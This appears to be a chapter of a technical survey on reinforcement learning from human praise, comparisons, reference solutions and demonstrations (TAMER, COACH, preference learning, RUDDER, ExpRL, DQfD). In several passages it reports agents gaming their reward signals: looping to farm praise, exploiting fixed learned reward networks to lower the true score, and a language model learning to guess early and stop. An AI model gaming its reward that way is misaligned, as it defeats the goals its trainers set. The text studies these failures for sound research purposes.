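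COACH gives the trainer some control over how far back feedback reaches. On the robot that MacGlashan and colleagues used, it shifted each button press back by 0.2 seconds and applied it to an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions. For an ordinary press of +1 or −1, an action's weight halved with about every 0.45 seconds further back in time. For a press of +4, it halved about every four minutes, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence of actions at once.

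Brain signals could shorten the delay in human feedback. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews work that reads feedback from electrodes on the scalp. When someone sees an error, the voltage dips after 80 to 300 milliseconds and peaks after 200 to 500. But the person must notice the error first, and in Bowling that may not happen until the pins have fallen.

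### Does feedback remove the credit assignment problem?

Knox and Stone argued in 2009 that an attentive trainer removes the credit assignment problem of reinforcement learning. The trainer considers an action's long-term effects and gives feedback moments later, so the agent only has to work out which of its recent actions the feedback refers to. The task then becomes supervised learning, with the state and action as the input and the feedback as the label.

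How much feedback on each action helps depends on what the agent can already learn from the task. In the ordinary lock, a wrong action ends the attempt, so the agent learns nothing new from criticism. Suppose instead that wrong actions don't end the attempt and the agent learns only after the 20th step whether all its choices were right. An agent that tried the combinations one by one would need about 524,000 attempts on average. If someone who knew the combination judged all 20 actions during the first attempt, the agent could open the lock on the second.

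The argument holds only if a person can recognise a good action before its result is known. This is easy in Skiing, where anyone can see the skier miss a gate long before the penalty arrives. The Bowling trainers, however, often seem to have judged the result rather than the throw, so the algorithm had to spread credit over nearly 80 time steps, most of them irrelevant. Knox and Stone left tasks with hidden behaviour or delayed results to future work.

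In experiments with Tetris and Mountain Car, human feedback gave agents a fast start. Nine people trained Tetris agents, which cleared an average of 66 lines per game by their third game, while the other published agents in the comparison cleared 5 or fewer. But methods that searched directly for good policies cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game after thousands of games. Another 19 people trained Mountain Car agents. On average, these agents did better than the stronger of two conventional learners for the first five episodes, and about as well as it after that.

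### Bowling, Skiing and Minecraft

Deep TAMER showed that a few minutes of feedback could train an agent whose only input is pixels. Nine trainers each played two games of Bowling, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes, giving roughly 1,000 feedback signals per session. The agents' average score passed the trainers' average after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's after 15. Six of the nine agents beat their trainer. Ordinary deep reinforcement learning agents scored between 35 and 70 out of 270 even after days of training.

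Beating trainers who had played two recorded games is a modest achievement, but the stronger result against the professional supports the idea that a person can judge play they could not produce. Bowling suits the method unusually well, though, because only a few decisions per throw matter. Warnell and colleagues had also pretrained the image-processing part of the network on recordings of random play, so the feedback only had to train a small network on top of it.

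*FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) combined human feedback with the game's own reward. People watched recordings of the agent's play, slowed down where that helped, and marked actions and states as good or bad. A network with ten output branches for actions and ten for states learned to predict these labels. If the branches agreed closely enough, the agent received an extra 0.2 for taking the action the network rated best and 0.1 for reaching a state it predicted to be good.

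FRESH averaged 187 in Bowling, 21% more than the professional. Xiao and colleagues give an average of about 180 for Deep TAMER. In Skiing, FRESH scored −4,400, which matched the professional. Following the predicted best action without any reinforcement learning gave a lower score in Skiing, so the game's reward contributed something that the labels lacked. Before training began, people gave 500 labels on random play in Bowling and 5,000 in Skiing, and they gave more every 30 episodes. Xiao and colleagues don't report how many people gave the labels or how long it took. In the same year, Agent57 beat the human benchmark in both games with no human feedback.

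Deep COACH needed far fewer signals, but the evidence for it is weaker. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) put an agent in a room in Minecraft, slowed to a fifth of its normal speed. Two of them trained it to walk to a gold block and to patrol the walls. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 signals. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it stopped often on patrol. Feedback meant for left turns and right turns fell into overlapping time windows, and the agent sometimes kept switching between the two. Both trainers knew how the algorithms worked, so the comparison is weak evidence of how other people would fare.

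### Praise depends on what the agent usually does

TAMER assumes that the right feedback for an action in a given state stays the same throughout training. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with paid online participants, who trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After every step, participants moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. They had learned beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. The dog behaved accordingly in the first two rounds, but in the third, every dog took the same safe, roundabout route.

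Participants gave the formerly bad dog an average of +9.8 for the first step of that round, but gave the alright dog −18.3 and the good dog −10.8 for the same step. The bad dog's score differed significantly from the other two, so the sign of the feedback depended on what the dog had done before.

An action's advantage depends on the agent's current behaviour. Suppose three actions have values of 1, 2 and 3. When the agent nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about +1. When the agent nearly always takes the best, the middle one has an advantage of about −1. A trainer who first praises the middle action and later criticises it gives COACH the right signal both times, but gives TAMER contradictory data. An action's advantage also shrinks to zero as the agent adopts it, which could explain why people give less feedback over time, though fatigue could also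 explain this.

The results of the dog experiment only partly match the advantage. The alright dog behaved as it always had, so its advantage was zero, yet it received the harshest average score. Participants apparently also compared its behaviour with what they wanted it to do.

Taken literally, the advantage reading would make feedback useless where the agent needs it most. Under random play, the right first action in the lock has an advantage of less than one millionth, yet a person who knew the combination would surely praise it as warmly as the last one. To derive how an advantage can switch from praise to criticism, MacGlashan and colleagues assume that the agent already acts perfectly in every other state. If it did so in the lock, the right action would have an advantage of 1/2 at any step where the agent still guessed. Useful praise therefore seems to depend both on what this agent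 usually does in a state and on what a competent agent could achieve from there, which the agent can't yet learn from its own experience.

A robot experiment showed what can happen when an algorithm is based on the wrong assumption about what feedback means. One of COACH's developers used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simplest but tended to forget earlier lessons. In one TAMER test, the trainer taught the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using a rapid burst of presses that added up to a large signal, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it with a single press, it drove forward.

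The single press of praise had lowered TAMER's prediction for staying still. For example, if the predictions had been 4 for staying and 3 for driving, a press worth 1 at a learning rate of 0.5 would have cut the prediction for staying to 2.5, below the prediction for driving. Under COACH, by contrast, praise always makes an action more likely.

### The loop problem

Treating feedback as a reward can also send an agent round in circles, as happened with the simulated bicycle. Imagine a corridor with a goal five steps away and a trainer who gives +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back. With $\gamma = 0.99$, walking straight to the goal is worth

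$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^3 + 0.99^4 \approx 4.9.$$

Stepping forward and back for ever is worth

$$\frac{1 - 0.5 \times 0.99}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 25.4.$$

An agent that maximises praise will never finish. It can even walk to the last square before the goal and turn round, which is worthwhile in this corridor whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.82. If the trainer gave −1 for each step back, the agent would gain nothing from the loop, as with potential-based shaping.

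People often don't punish consistently. When Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had people train an agent in a virtual kitchen, the trainers gave more reward than punishment. An agent that tries to maximise such feedback can learn to repeat a loop of actions that earns more praise than criticism. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call these loops "positive circuits". MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 2015 study by Mark Ho and others, in which treating human feedback as a reward often produced them. They conclude that people use feedback to comment on behaviour, not to give the agent points to accumulate. A trainer who says "good" after each forward step means "keep going", and would be surprised to see the agent step back to hear it again.

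Trainers don't always give more praise than criticism. In the Minecraft experiments most early feedback was negative, and FRESH's trainers gave about one "good" for every five "bad". Untrained agents make many mistakes. Trainers also differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues cite research by Robert Loftin and others, which found that some people mainly rewarded, some mainly punished and some gave hardly any feedback, and that experience of training pets was one of the influences.

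Even when most feedback is negative, an agent can get stuck in loops if the algorithm doesn't use the criticism. FRESH gave a bonus for actions and states predicted to be good but no penalty for bad ones, so the agent could still gain reward by lingering. Xiao and colleagues noticed that agents might get stuck this way early in training, and added a penalty that cancelled the bonus when the screen barely changed.

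### Short-sighted agents and their cost

TAMER avoids the loop by setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0. In the corridor, the agent compares +1 for going forward with −0.5 for going back, and goes forward every time. Knox and Stone found that earlier projects had also used low discount factors, apparently without anyone noticing the pattern. Discount factors below 0.9 are rare in ordinary reinforcement learning, but projects with human rewards had used 0.7, 0.75 and 0.9. One used 0.99 with time steps of 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead kept only 13% of its weight. In the corridor example, a discount factor of 0.75 would prevent the loop, but 0.9 would not.

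A short-sighted agent can't plan. It learns only which actions drew praise in which situations, so the trainer has to give feedback on every part of the task. If the trainer rewards only arrival at the goal, the agent learns nothing about how to get there. A far-sighted agent could learn the route from that reward alone.

Knox and Stone made far-sighted learning work in simple tasks by letting the task continue after the agent reached the goal. If the agent returns to the start of the corridor after each success and later rewards still count, walking to the goal repeatedly earns 1 per step, for a discounted total of 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$, compared with about 25 for the loop. In their user studies, agents trained this way learned successfully with high discount factors. The problem returned when the agent updated nearby states more often than distant ones, which they tested because larger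 tasks may require it.

### Combining feedback with the task reward

Another way to account for long-term consequences is to learn from the task reward as well. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) took two finished TAMER models for Mountain Car, one from a typical trainer and one from the best of 19. They used each model in eight ways to help SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, and ran at least 30 trials of 500 episodes for each combination. The table ranks the methods roughly by total task reward when SARSA's estimates started low.

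| Use of the trained model $\hat H$ | Result |
|---|---|
| Add it to the Q-values only when choosing an action, with a fading weight | Best with both models |
| Let it choose the action outright, with a fading probability | Second best |
| Add it to the task reward, with a fading weight | Better than SARSA alone |
| Add it permanently to the Q-values | Better than SARSA alone |
| Use it to set the starting Q-values | Small, unreliable gain |
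| Turn it into a potential | Very little effect |
| Offer its favourite action as an extra option | Helped with the best trainer's model, harmed with the typical one |
| Give its prediction to the learner as an extra input | Worse than SARSA alone |

The two winning methods affect only the agent's actions, not its learning updates. Policy invariant explicit shaping later used the same principle. The weight fell by 2% per episode, so 13% of it remained after 100 episodes and almost nothing after 500. The two winning methods were also the only ones to earn more in total than the best trainer's model alone. When Knox and Stone extended the comparison in 2012, influencing the choice of action again worked better than altering the updates. They also let people give feedback while the agent was learning from the task reward. DQN-TAMER (2018) applied a similar idea to neural networks, training the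 two kinds of agent side by side and averaging their policies.

Starting values mattered here, as they do with potentials. SARSA alone learned best when its estimates started at 0, which is optimistic in a task that subtracts 1 point per step. With guidance, it nearly always did better when they started at about −120, because with the optimistic start, the actions the trainer favoured soon looked worse than actions the agent had never tried.

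Knox and Stone set the potential of each state to the highest praise they predicted for any action there, which discards the comparison between actions and keeps only a rating of the state. Almost none of the benefit of the feedback remained. They therefore suggest that feedback mostly shows the agent which action is better in a given state and gives little information about which states are better. Alternatively, the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which had no use for ratings of states.

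## Judging partial progress from comparisons and reference solutions

Knox and Stone's results suggest that praise for single actions gives little information about which states are better. A progress estimate provides that information by scoring how close an unfinished or failed attempt came to success. In the combination lock, the score could be the number of correct steps divided by 20. Sixteen failed attempts would then receive different scores, so GRPO would give a positive advantage to an attempt that got six steps right and a negative one to an attempt that failed immediately.

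The harm from a wrong estimate depends on how the algorithm uses it. If the estimate replaces the task reward, an error can make the wrong behaviour optimal. If the algorithm instead uses the estimate to redistribute the task reward to earlier steps, keeping each attempt's total the same, errors slow learning but leave the best policy unchanged. If the estimate only directs exploration, errors waste attempts but never enter the policy's training signal.

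### Comparisons as a reward

Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents on people's comparisons of short video clips in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A neural network assigns a reward $\hat r(o)$ to each observation $o$. The method assumes that a person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ with probability

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_{o \in \sigma^1} \hat r(o)}{\exp \sum_{o \in \sigma^1} \hat r(o) + \exp \sum_{o \in \sigma^2} \hat r(o)}.$$

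If the predicted totals are 2 and 1, the predicted chance that the person chooses the first clip is 73%. Training adjusts $\hat r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and the agent learns from $\hat r$ in place of the task reward. But a comparison doesn't record how much better one clip is, so a clip worth 11 points and a clip worth 100 get the same result against a clip worth 10.

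Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, applied this method to nine games and hid the score from the agent. Each clip lasted 1.7 seconds, and the longest schedule used 6,800 comparisons. In most runs, a program made the comparisons from the hidden score, so the results show how well the method works when the annotator always agrees with the score. Some agents first imitated a few episodes played by an expert game tester.

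Without demonstrations, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Rewards in these games are so sparse that many pairs of clips contain none, and comparing them gives no information. Demonstrations took the agent to places where clips differed. The experimenters also generated comparisons automatically by ranking the expert's clips above the agent's early ones. With demonstrations and these automatic comparisons, agents averaged about 3,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye, compared with the expert's 33,000 and 72,000. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough to improve performance significantly. In Enduro, where the expert played poorly, demonstrations made performance worse.

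Human annotators did clearly worse than the program in three games and better in only one. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, which trapped it in repetitive behaviour similar to the loops that praise can cause.

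Ibarz and colleagues then stopped updating reward networks from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found behaviour that earned high predicted reward but lowered the true score. This exploitation persisted only with the fixed networks. In the original runs, annotators had kept comparing new clips, so they could mark such behaviour down soon after it appeared. Human comparisons therefore protect against exploitation only if someone keeps judging the agent and the fault is visible in a clip of under two seconds.

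### Comparisons that only choose where to explore

*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) uses human comparisons to guide exploration but doesn't train the policy on them. Its method, Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), asks people which of two states is closer to a goal and trains a goal selector on their answers. The selector rates the states the agent has already visited. The agent picks one of these states, usually a highly rated one, returns to it and acts at random from there.

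The policy learns from the resulting data by hindsight relabelling. If the agent took action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and reached $s_{t+h}$ some steps later, that action becomes a training example of how to get from $s_t$ to $s_{t+h}$, whatever the agent was trying to do. The people's answers affect which examples the agent collects, but not their labels.

The combination lock shows how much wrong answers can slow the agent down. Suppose the agent can return without error to any point it has reached. If the selector always sends it to the furthest point, it opens the lock in 21 attempts on average. If the selector picks among the reached points at random, the agent needs about 107. If the selector always picked the start, the agent would again need the full million. HuGE therefore never rules out a visited state entirely, which makes it somewhat slower when the ratings are right.

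In six simulated tasks with computer-generated answers, HuGE did better than training on a reward learned from the same kind of comparison. Noisier answers slowed it down, but it still found a solution. For a simulated kitchen task, 109 people in 13 countries gave 2,678 answers, and the agent learned faster than with computer-generated ones. A real robot learned to pick up and place an object in 20 hours with about 130 answers, although it also started with five demonstrations.

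HuGE works only for tasks that consist of reaching a goal state. It also trains the policy to copy any route that reached a state, so the policy can learn a detour even if every human answer was right.

### Moving a delayed reward to the steps that earned it

If the agent already succeeds sometimes, a progress estimate can help with credit assignment instead. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, train a network with a memory to read an attempt step by step and predict its final return. If $g_t$ is the prediction after step $t$, the redistributed reward for that step is

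$$g_t - g_{t-1}, \qquad \text{with } g_{-1} = 0.$$

At the end, the agent also receives the difference between the true return and the last prediction. The rewards then sum to the original return, so with $\gamma = 1$ the best policy stays the same, as it does with potentials.

In the task where only the first of 20 choices counts, once the network has seen enough wins and losses, it predicts 1 after the first step if the choice was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the prediction doesn't change after that. This moves the reward for a win from step 20 to step 1. In the ideal case, each redistributed reward equals the change in Q-value from one step to the next. The expected reward after the current step is then zero, so the agent can learn an action's value by averaging its immediate rewards.

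The last screen of a game often shows the result, so the network could predict the return from that screen and ignore the actions that caused it. To prevent this, Arjona-Medina and colleagues also give the network the difference between successive frames. PPO, a common policy-gradient method, learned faster with RUDDER than without it in 32 of 52 Atari games and ended with higher scores in 29. The gains were larger in four games with delayed rewards, including Bowling. Training the network takes extra time, and a badly trained one can create misleading rewards. Later methods don't need such a sequence model. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that spreads the return evenly over all steps and another that fits a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the return.

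RUDDER can't help with the ordinary lock before the first success. Every return is zero, so the network learns to predict zero and has nothing to redistribute. Demonstrations can supply the missing successes, but the network usually needs many of them. Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2020), in *Align-RUDDER*, replace it with a technique that biologists use to compare proteins:

1. Group the changes between successive states into a small number of events, such as gaining an item.
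2. Give a high score for matching an event with the same event, especially a rare one, and a low score for matching different events.
3. Line up the demonstrations so that shared events fall in the same columns, leaving gaps where necessary.
4. Turn the columns into a profile that shows which events matter at which point.
5. Compare each new attempt with the profile after every step, and pay the agent for the rise in its matching score.

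A final correction again makes the total equal to the true return, so a failed attempt with a return of zero loses everything it gained along the way. As with potentials, this helps methods that learn from single steps but not those that score only whole attempts.

In the video game Minecraft, Patil and colleagues gave a reward only for mining a diamond. They aligned ten human demonstrations, used the resulting profile to divide the task into 31 sub-tasks and trained a separate agent for each, starting with behaviour cloning. The combined agent found a diamond in 0.1% of attempts. This rate is low, but an agent with a 50% chance of completing each sub-task would succeed only about once in two billion attempts. The result doesn't separate the effect of reward redistribution from that of cloning. The method also assumes that the demonstrators followed a similar strategy. If their demonstrations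 share no events, the reward returns to the end of the attempt.

### Stage rewards from a few demonstrations

Many robot tasks have obvious stages, such as grasping an object, lifting it and putting it down. A program can often detect which stage the robot has reached, but this gives no guidance within a stage. DEMO³, a method from López Escoriza, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Stage Manipulation with Demonstration-Augmented Reward, Policy, and World Model Learning*, fills that gap. For each stage $k$, a classifier $\delta_k$ learns to tell states that led to a later stage from states that didn't, using both the demonstrations and the robot's own attempts. The reward is

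$$\hat r_t = k + \beta \tanh \delta_k(z_t), \qquad \beta \le \tfrac{1}{3},$$

where $z_t$ is the network's internal summary of the camera images and the robot's position. The limit on $\beta$ means that even the best-rated state in one stage earns less than the worst-rated state in the next. Classifier errors can mislead the robot within a stage but can't make an earlier stage pay more per step.

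DEMO³ was tested only in simulation. On five manipulation tasks with 5 to 100 demonstrations each, it succeeded in 76% of attempts on average, compared with 34% for the best competing method, which also used the demonstrations but didn't learn a reward. On another set of five tasks the difference was smaller, 78% to 71%, and on a third set a different method did slightly better. When López Escoriza and colleagues removed the learned reward, much of the advantage over an agent without demonstrations remained, because the robot still started from a cloned policy and drew half its training data from demonstrations. The learned reward mattered most in long tasks with few demonstrations.

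### Scoring reasoning against a hidden solution

Written reasoning rarely has stages that a simple program can detect, but many mathematics problems come with a human-written solution. In *ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), the model being trained sees only the problem, and a language model acting as a judge compares each of the trained model's attempts with the solution. The judge scores each attempt from 1 to 5, and the method rescales the score to a number $s$ between 0 and 1.

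One version of ExpRL gives GRPO the score of the whole attempt. The other divides the attempt into $T$ segments at its headings and scores the text up to the end of each. From the second segment on, a segment's advantage is the change in score that it brings:

$$A_t = s_t - s_{t-1}.$$

The first segment has no earlier score to subtract, so the method subtracts the final score instead, which gives $A_1 = s_1 - s_T$.

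If the scores are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.5, the second segment gets +0.5 and the third −0.25. The first gets −0.25 because the attempt ended with a higher score than it started with. This rule for the first segment is odd because it discourages a modest opening that leads to a good solution and encourages a promising one that leads to a poor solution. Two other ways of computing the advantages gave similar results, so the choice may matter little in practice. In the published instructions, the judge is asked to assess a single step rather than all the text so far, which doesn't match the description of the formula.

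The experimenters trained a model with 4 billion parameters on problems it had failed to solve in 64 attempts. A copy of the model served as the judge. They used ExpRL for 230 training steps, then ordinary GRPO for 500 steps, during which they rewarded only correct final answers. Other models spent the first stage imitating the solutions, training on the final answer alone or learning by self-distillation, in which the model learns to match the word-by-word predictions of a copy that can see the solution. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that succeeded on two mathematics competitions. The original model scored 51% on AIME 2026 and 41% on HMMT 2025.

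| First stage | AIME after first stage | AIME after both stages | HMMT after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the solutions | 6 | 30 | 20 |
| Reward for the final answer | 51 | 59 | 43 |
| Self-distillation | 54 | 58 | 46 |
| ExpRL, whole attempt | 57 | 62 | 49 |
| ExpRL, segments | 58 | 63 | 48 |

Training the model to imitate the reference solutions made it much worse, while scoring its own attempts against the same solutions helped. ExpRL's lead over training on the final answer is less certain, because AIME has only 30 problems a year and a lead of four or five points is between one and two problems. Xiang and colleagues also wanted to widen the range of problems the model could solve at all, which they measured by pass@16, the probability that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. After the first stage, pass@16 on AIME 2026 was 81% with either version of ExpRL and 80% for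 the original model. It rose by one to five points on the other competitions.

In mathematics, the judge's accuracy depends heavily on the reference solution. The average of its error rates on correct and incorrect attempts was 18% with the right solution, 39% without a solution, and 50%, no better than chance, with the solution to a different problem. A judge with 0.6 billion parameters was close to chance even with the right solution. For programming tasks, the solution made almost no difference. Training a larger model on the results of running the code brought it to 55% on these tasks, compared with 42% for ExpRL.

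### When every attempt fails

Many methods for language models are meant to give useful feedback before the final answer without a reference solution. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested several on a task where the model had no successes at the start. The model receives a list of connections in a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten nodes each, and must find the path from the centre to a given endpoint. A model with 1.5 billion parameters never produced a correct path.

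VinePPO, the method they used for credit assignment, judges each reasoning step by letting the model finish the attempt several times from just before the step and several times from just after it. The step's advantage is the difference between the two success rates,

$$\hat A_{\text{step}} = \hat V_{\text{after}} - \hat V_{\text{before}}.$$

The model never succeeded from either point, so each advantage was $0 - 0$, and the feedback at every step was zero.

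A second method, Progress Rewards, has another model finish the learner's attempts. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two helpers, which could already solve about 65% and 85% of the problems. With these helpers, 50% to 60% of the steps had nonzero advantages early in training, but the learner still never solved a problem and often ended up repeating characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers were too different from the learner. Even if a skilled helper succeeds after a given step, that step may not help a model that can't continue in the same way.

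A third method encourages variety by rewarding the best of several attempts. When nearly every attempt fails, it puts very large weights on the failures. These weights pushed the model away from its previous answers so strongly that its output broke down into repetition. All three methods worked on networks with three branches of three nodes, where the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time.

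Adding easier problems to the training let the model solve the original task without changing the basic algorithm, a variant of GRPO. Half the training problems were networks with five branches of five nodes, which the model could sometimes solve. The 65% helper had trained only on these smaller networks, which shows how well the skill transferred. But the easier problems had to require the right skill. When they had two branches of five nodes, the model learned to check only two branches, and when they had five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer without backtracking. Neither mixture helped with the large networks, but a mixture of all four sizes did, so a trainer does not need to know in advance which problems are suitable.

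A score based on a reference solution avoids the $0 - 0$ problem because no attempt has to succeed. Someone who knows the combination can give a failed attempt at the lock 3 out of 20. The scores still have to differ between attempts, since GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every attempt scores 3. Prakash and Buvanesh didn't test such scores, and ExpRL's problems were not quite as hard for its model, since training on the final answer alone also improved it.

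Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*. They list the intermediate results in a reference solution and reward each part of an attempt for the new ones it reaches, as judged by a separate Gemini model. In one experiment, they trained a model on problems it never solved within the training limit of 4,000 tokens, or word fragments. Training still raised its success rate in tests with a limit of 16,000 tokens. The model also did better than models trained with POPE, a method that starts the learner partway through a reference solution.

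If the reward only counts the intermediate results reached, a failed attempt that reaches many of them can earn more than a correct solution by another route. Fu and colleagues therefore give any attempt that reaches the answer credit for every result on the list. They prove that the best policies are then the same as under the task reward, provided that some policy can solve the problem every time. Without that condition, the guarantee can fail. For example, with ten results on the list, a policy that solves the problem 60% of the time and otherwise reaches none of them earns 6 on average, while one that always reaches nine but never the answer earns 9.

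Raising the training limit from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens made the final model worse. The model could occasionally reach an answer before running out of tokens, and it learned to guess early and stop. With the 4,000-token limit, guessing never earned a reward, so all the reward came from intermediate results.

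## Demonstrations as training data

A learner can train on the actions recorded in a demonstration, as well as use the demonstration as a standard for scoring attempts. Each recorded step consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, the same four items an agent stores from its own play. The methods below use these steps to update the learner, but the learner's own policy still chooses its actions during training.

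Behaviour cloning doesn't use the task reward, so a cloned policy copies the demonstrator's mistakes and can't discover that another action works better. Small errors can also lead it into states that the demonstrator never visited, where it has no example to copy. A learner with access to the task reward can recover from such errors and may outperform the demonstrator.

In the combination lock, an agent with a table of Q-values that start at zero can learn the solution from one demonstration and a single backward sweep over it. This is harder with a neural network, because it also estimates values for untried actions instead of leaving them at zero.

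### Actions missing from the recording

Suppose a network has learned that the right action in the lock's last state is worth 1, but overestimates the untried wrong action at 1.4. Q-learning moves each estimate towards the highest estimate in the next state, so the estimate for the right action at step 19 also rises to 1.4. Further updates carry the error back to the first step. An agent that was playing would soon try the wrong action, receive no reward and correct its estimate, but an agent that trains only on the recording never gets that correction.

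Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, built an algorithm, DQfD, around this problem. It first trains the network on the demonstrations alone for 750,000 updates, minimising a sum of four losses:

$$J = J_{DQ} + \lambda_1 J_n + \lambda_2 J_E + \lambda_3 J_{L2}.$$

$J_{DQ}$ is the one-step Q-learning error. It uses "double" Q-learning, in which the current network picks the best next action and an older copy supplies that action's value, which reduces overestimation. $J_n$ is the same kind of error over ten steps, with the target

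$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^9 r_{t+9} + \gamma^{10} \max_a Q(s_{t+10}, a).$$

In the lock, this target carries the final reward directly to steps 11 to 20, and one more round carries it to the first ten steps. $J_{L2}$ penalises large network weights, which makes it harder for the network to memorise a small set of recordings.

$J_E$ is the margin loss, which deals with the missing actions:

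$$J_E = \max_a \big[Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E, a)\big] - Q(s,a_E).$$

Here $a_E$ is the demonstrator's action, and $\ell$ is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. The loss is zero only when every other action's value is at least 0.8 below that of the demonstrator's action. In the example, the loss starts at $1.4 + 0.8 - 1 = 1.2$. Training then lowers the wrong action's value and raises the right one's, while the Q-learning loss pulls the right one back to 1. The two values settle near 0.2 and 1.

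Training with the margin loss alone would teach the network to copy the demonstrator, but this loss only ranks the actions within each state. It doesn't connect the values of one state with those of the next, so Q-learning would start from unreliable value estimates once the agent began to play.

After this first phase, the agent plays and adds its own steps to the replay buffer, but never overwrites the demonstrations. It continues to apply the margin loss only to the demonstrations. It samples a step more often if the network's last prediction for that step was far off, and gives demonstrations a bonus that makes them more likely to be sampled. The share of demonstrations in each batch therefore adjusts automatically. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, two of the hardest Atari games, this share grew during training, perhaps because the later parts of a recording become useful only when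 the agent reaches new screens.

Each margin-loss update corrects only the competing action that exceeds the limit most. *Learning from Pixels with Expert Observations* (2023) describes a stricter version that corrects every action above the limit. This version did considerably better than DQfD in block-building tasks with many possible actions.

### What DQfD gained on Atari

One person played each of 42 games three to twelve times, producing 5,574 to 75,472 recorded steps per game. Over the first million steps of play, DQfD outscored a similar agent without demonstrations in 41 games, and the other agent took 83 million steps on average to catch up. Cloning alone scored below the demonstrator in every game. DQfD beat the best demonstration in 14 games and failed to beat the worst in 13.

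DQfD also outscored all previously published deep reinforcement learning agents in 11 games. It scored 4,740 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the previous best was 3,706, and 40,908 in Private Eye, where the previous best was 15,807. Part of this lead may come from how DQfD scaled rewards. DQN cut every reward to at most 1 during training, so a find worth 25,000 points in Private Eye counted no more than one worth 10. Hester and colleagues used the logarithm of the reward, which preserves some of the difference. Their own agent without demonstrations also used the logarithm, so reward scaling doesn't affect the comparison over the first million steps. For Pitfall, where no earlier agent had scored above zero, they report DQfD's best average as 394 in one place and 50.8 in another.

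Hester and colleagues used Montezuma's Revenge and Q*bert to test whether DQfD's losses were necessary. They compared DQfD with two earlier methods that only put demonstrations in the replay buffer, and gave both the same ten-step targets and prioritised sampling as DQfD. Both did much worse than DQfD and worse than a third method with a different imitation loss. In these games, storing demonstrations in the buffer was not enough to make good use of them.

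### Robot arms and continuous actions

An Atari agent chooses among 18 actions, but a robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, so the margin loss can't be computed by comparing the demonstrated action with every alternative. DDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous actions, trains a critic to predict Q-values and adjusts the actor's output in the direction that raises the predicted Q-value.

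In *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017) added demonstrations to DDPG without an imitation loss. Their method, DDPGfD, keeps the demonstrations in the replay buffer permanently, uses prioritised sampling and multi-step targets, and makes 40 updates per environment step. For each insertion task, such as pushing a plug into a socket, a person guided a robot arm by hand through 100 demonstrations of about five seconds each.

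In four simulated tasks, DDPGfD rewarded only for completing the insertion did better than DDPG with a hand-tuned reward for getting closer to the goal. It usually finished in a quarter to half as many steps as the demonstrator. To learn to insert a plastic clip, it needed only one demonstration, even though that demonstration contained only one rewarded step. On a physical arm, DDPGfD learned faster than DDPG with the hand-tuned reward, but the experiment included only two runs.

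The demonstrations in these tasks lasted about 25 steps. Longer tasks gave a different answer about imitation. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, trained a simulated arm to stack up to six blocks, which takes as many as 250 steps. They recorded 100 demonstrations in virtual reality and combined DDPG with hindsight relabelling, which HuGE also uses. They also added an imitation loss for the actor:

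$$L_{BC} = \sum_i \|\pi(s_i) - a_i\|^2 \; \mathbb{1}\big[Q(s_i, a_i) > Q(s_i, \pi(s_i))\big].$$

The last factor, the Q-filter, is 1 when the critic values the demonstrator's action above the actor's, and 0 otherwise. If the critic values the demonstrator's action at 0.6 and the actor's at 0.4, the loss pulls the actor towards the demonstrator. Once the critic values the actor's action at 0.7, the filter becomes 0 and the pull stops. DQfD's margin loss has no such filter, so it goes on favouring the demonstrator's action after the agent has found a better one. Early in training, however, the critic's values are close to random, so the Q-filter turns imitation on and off almost at random.

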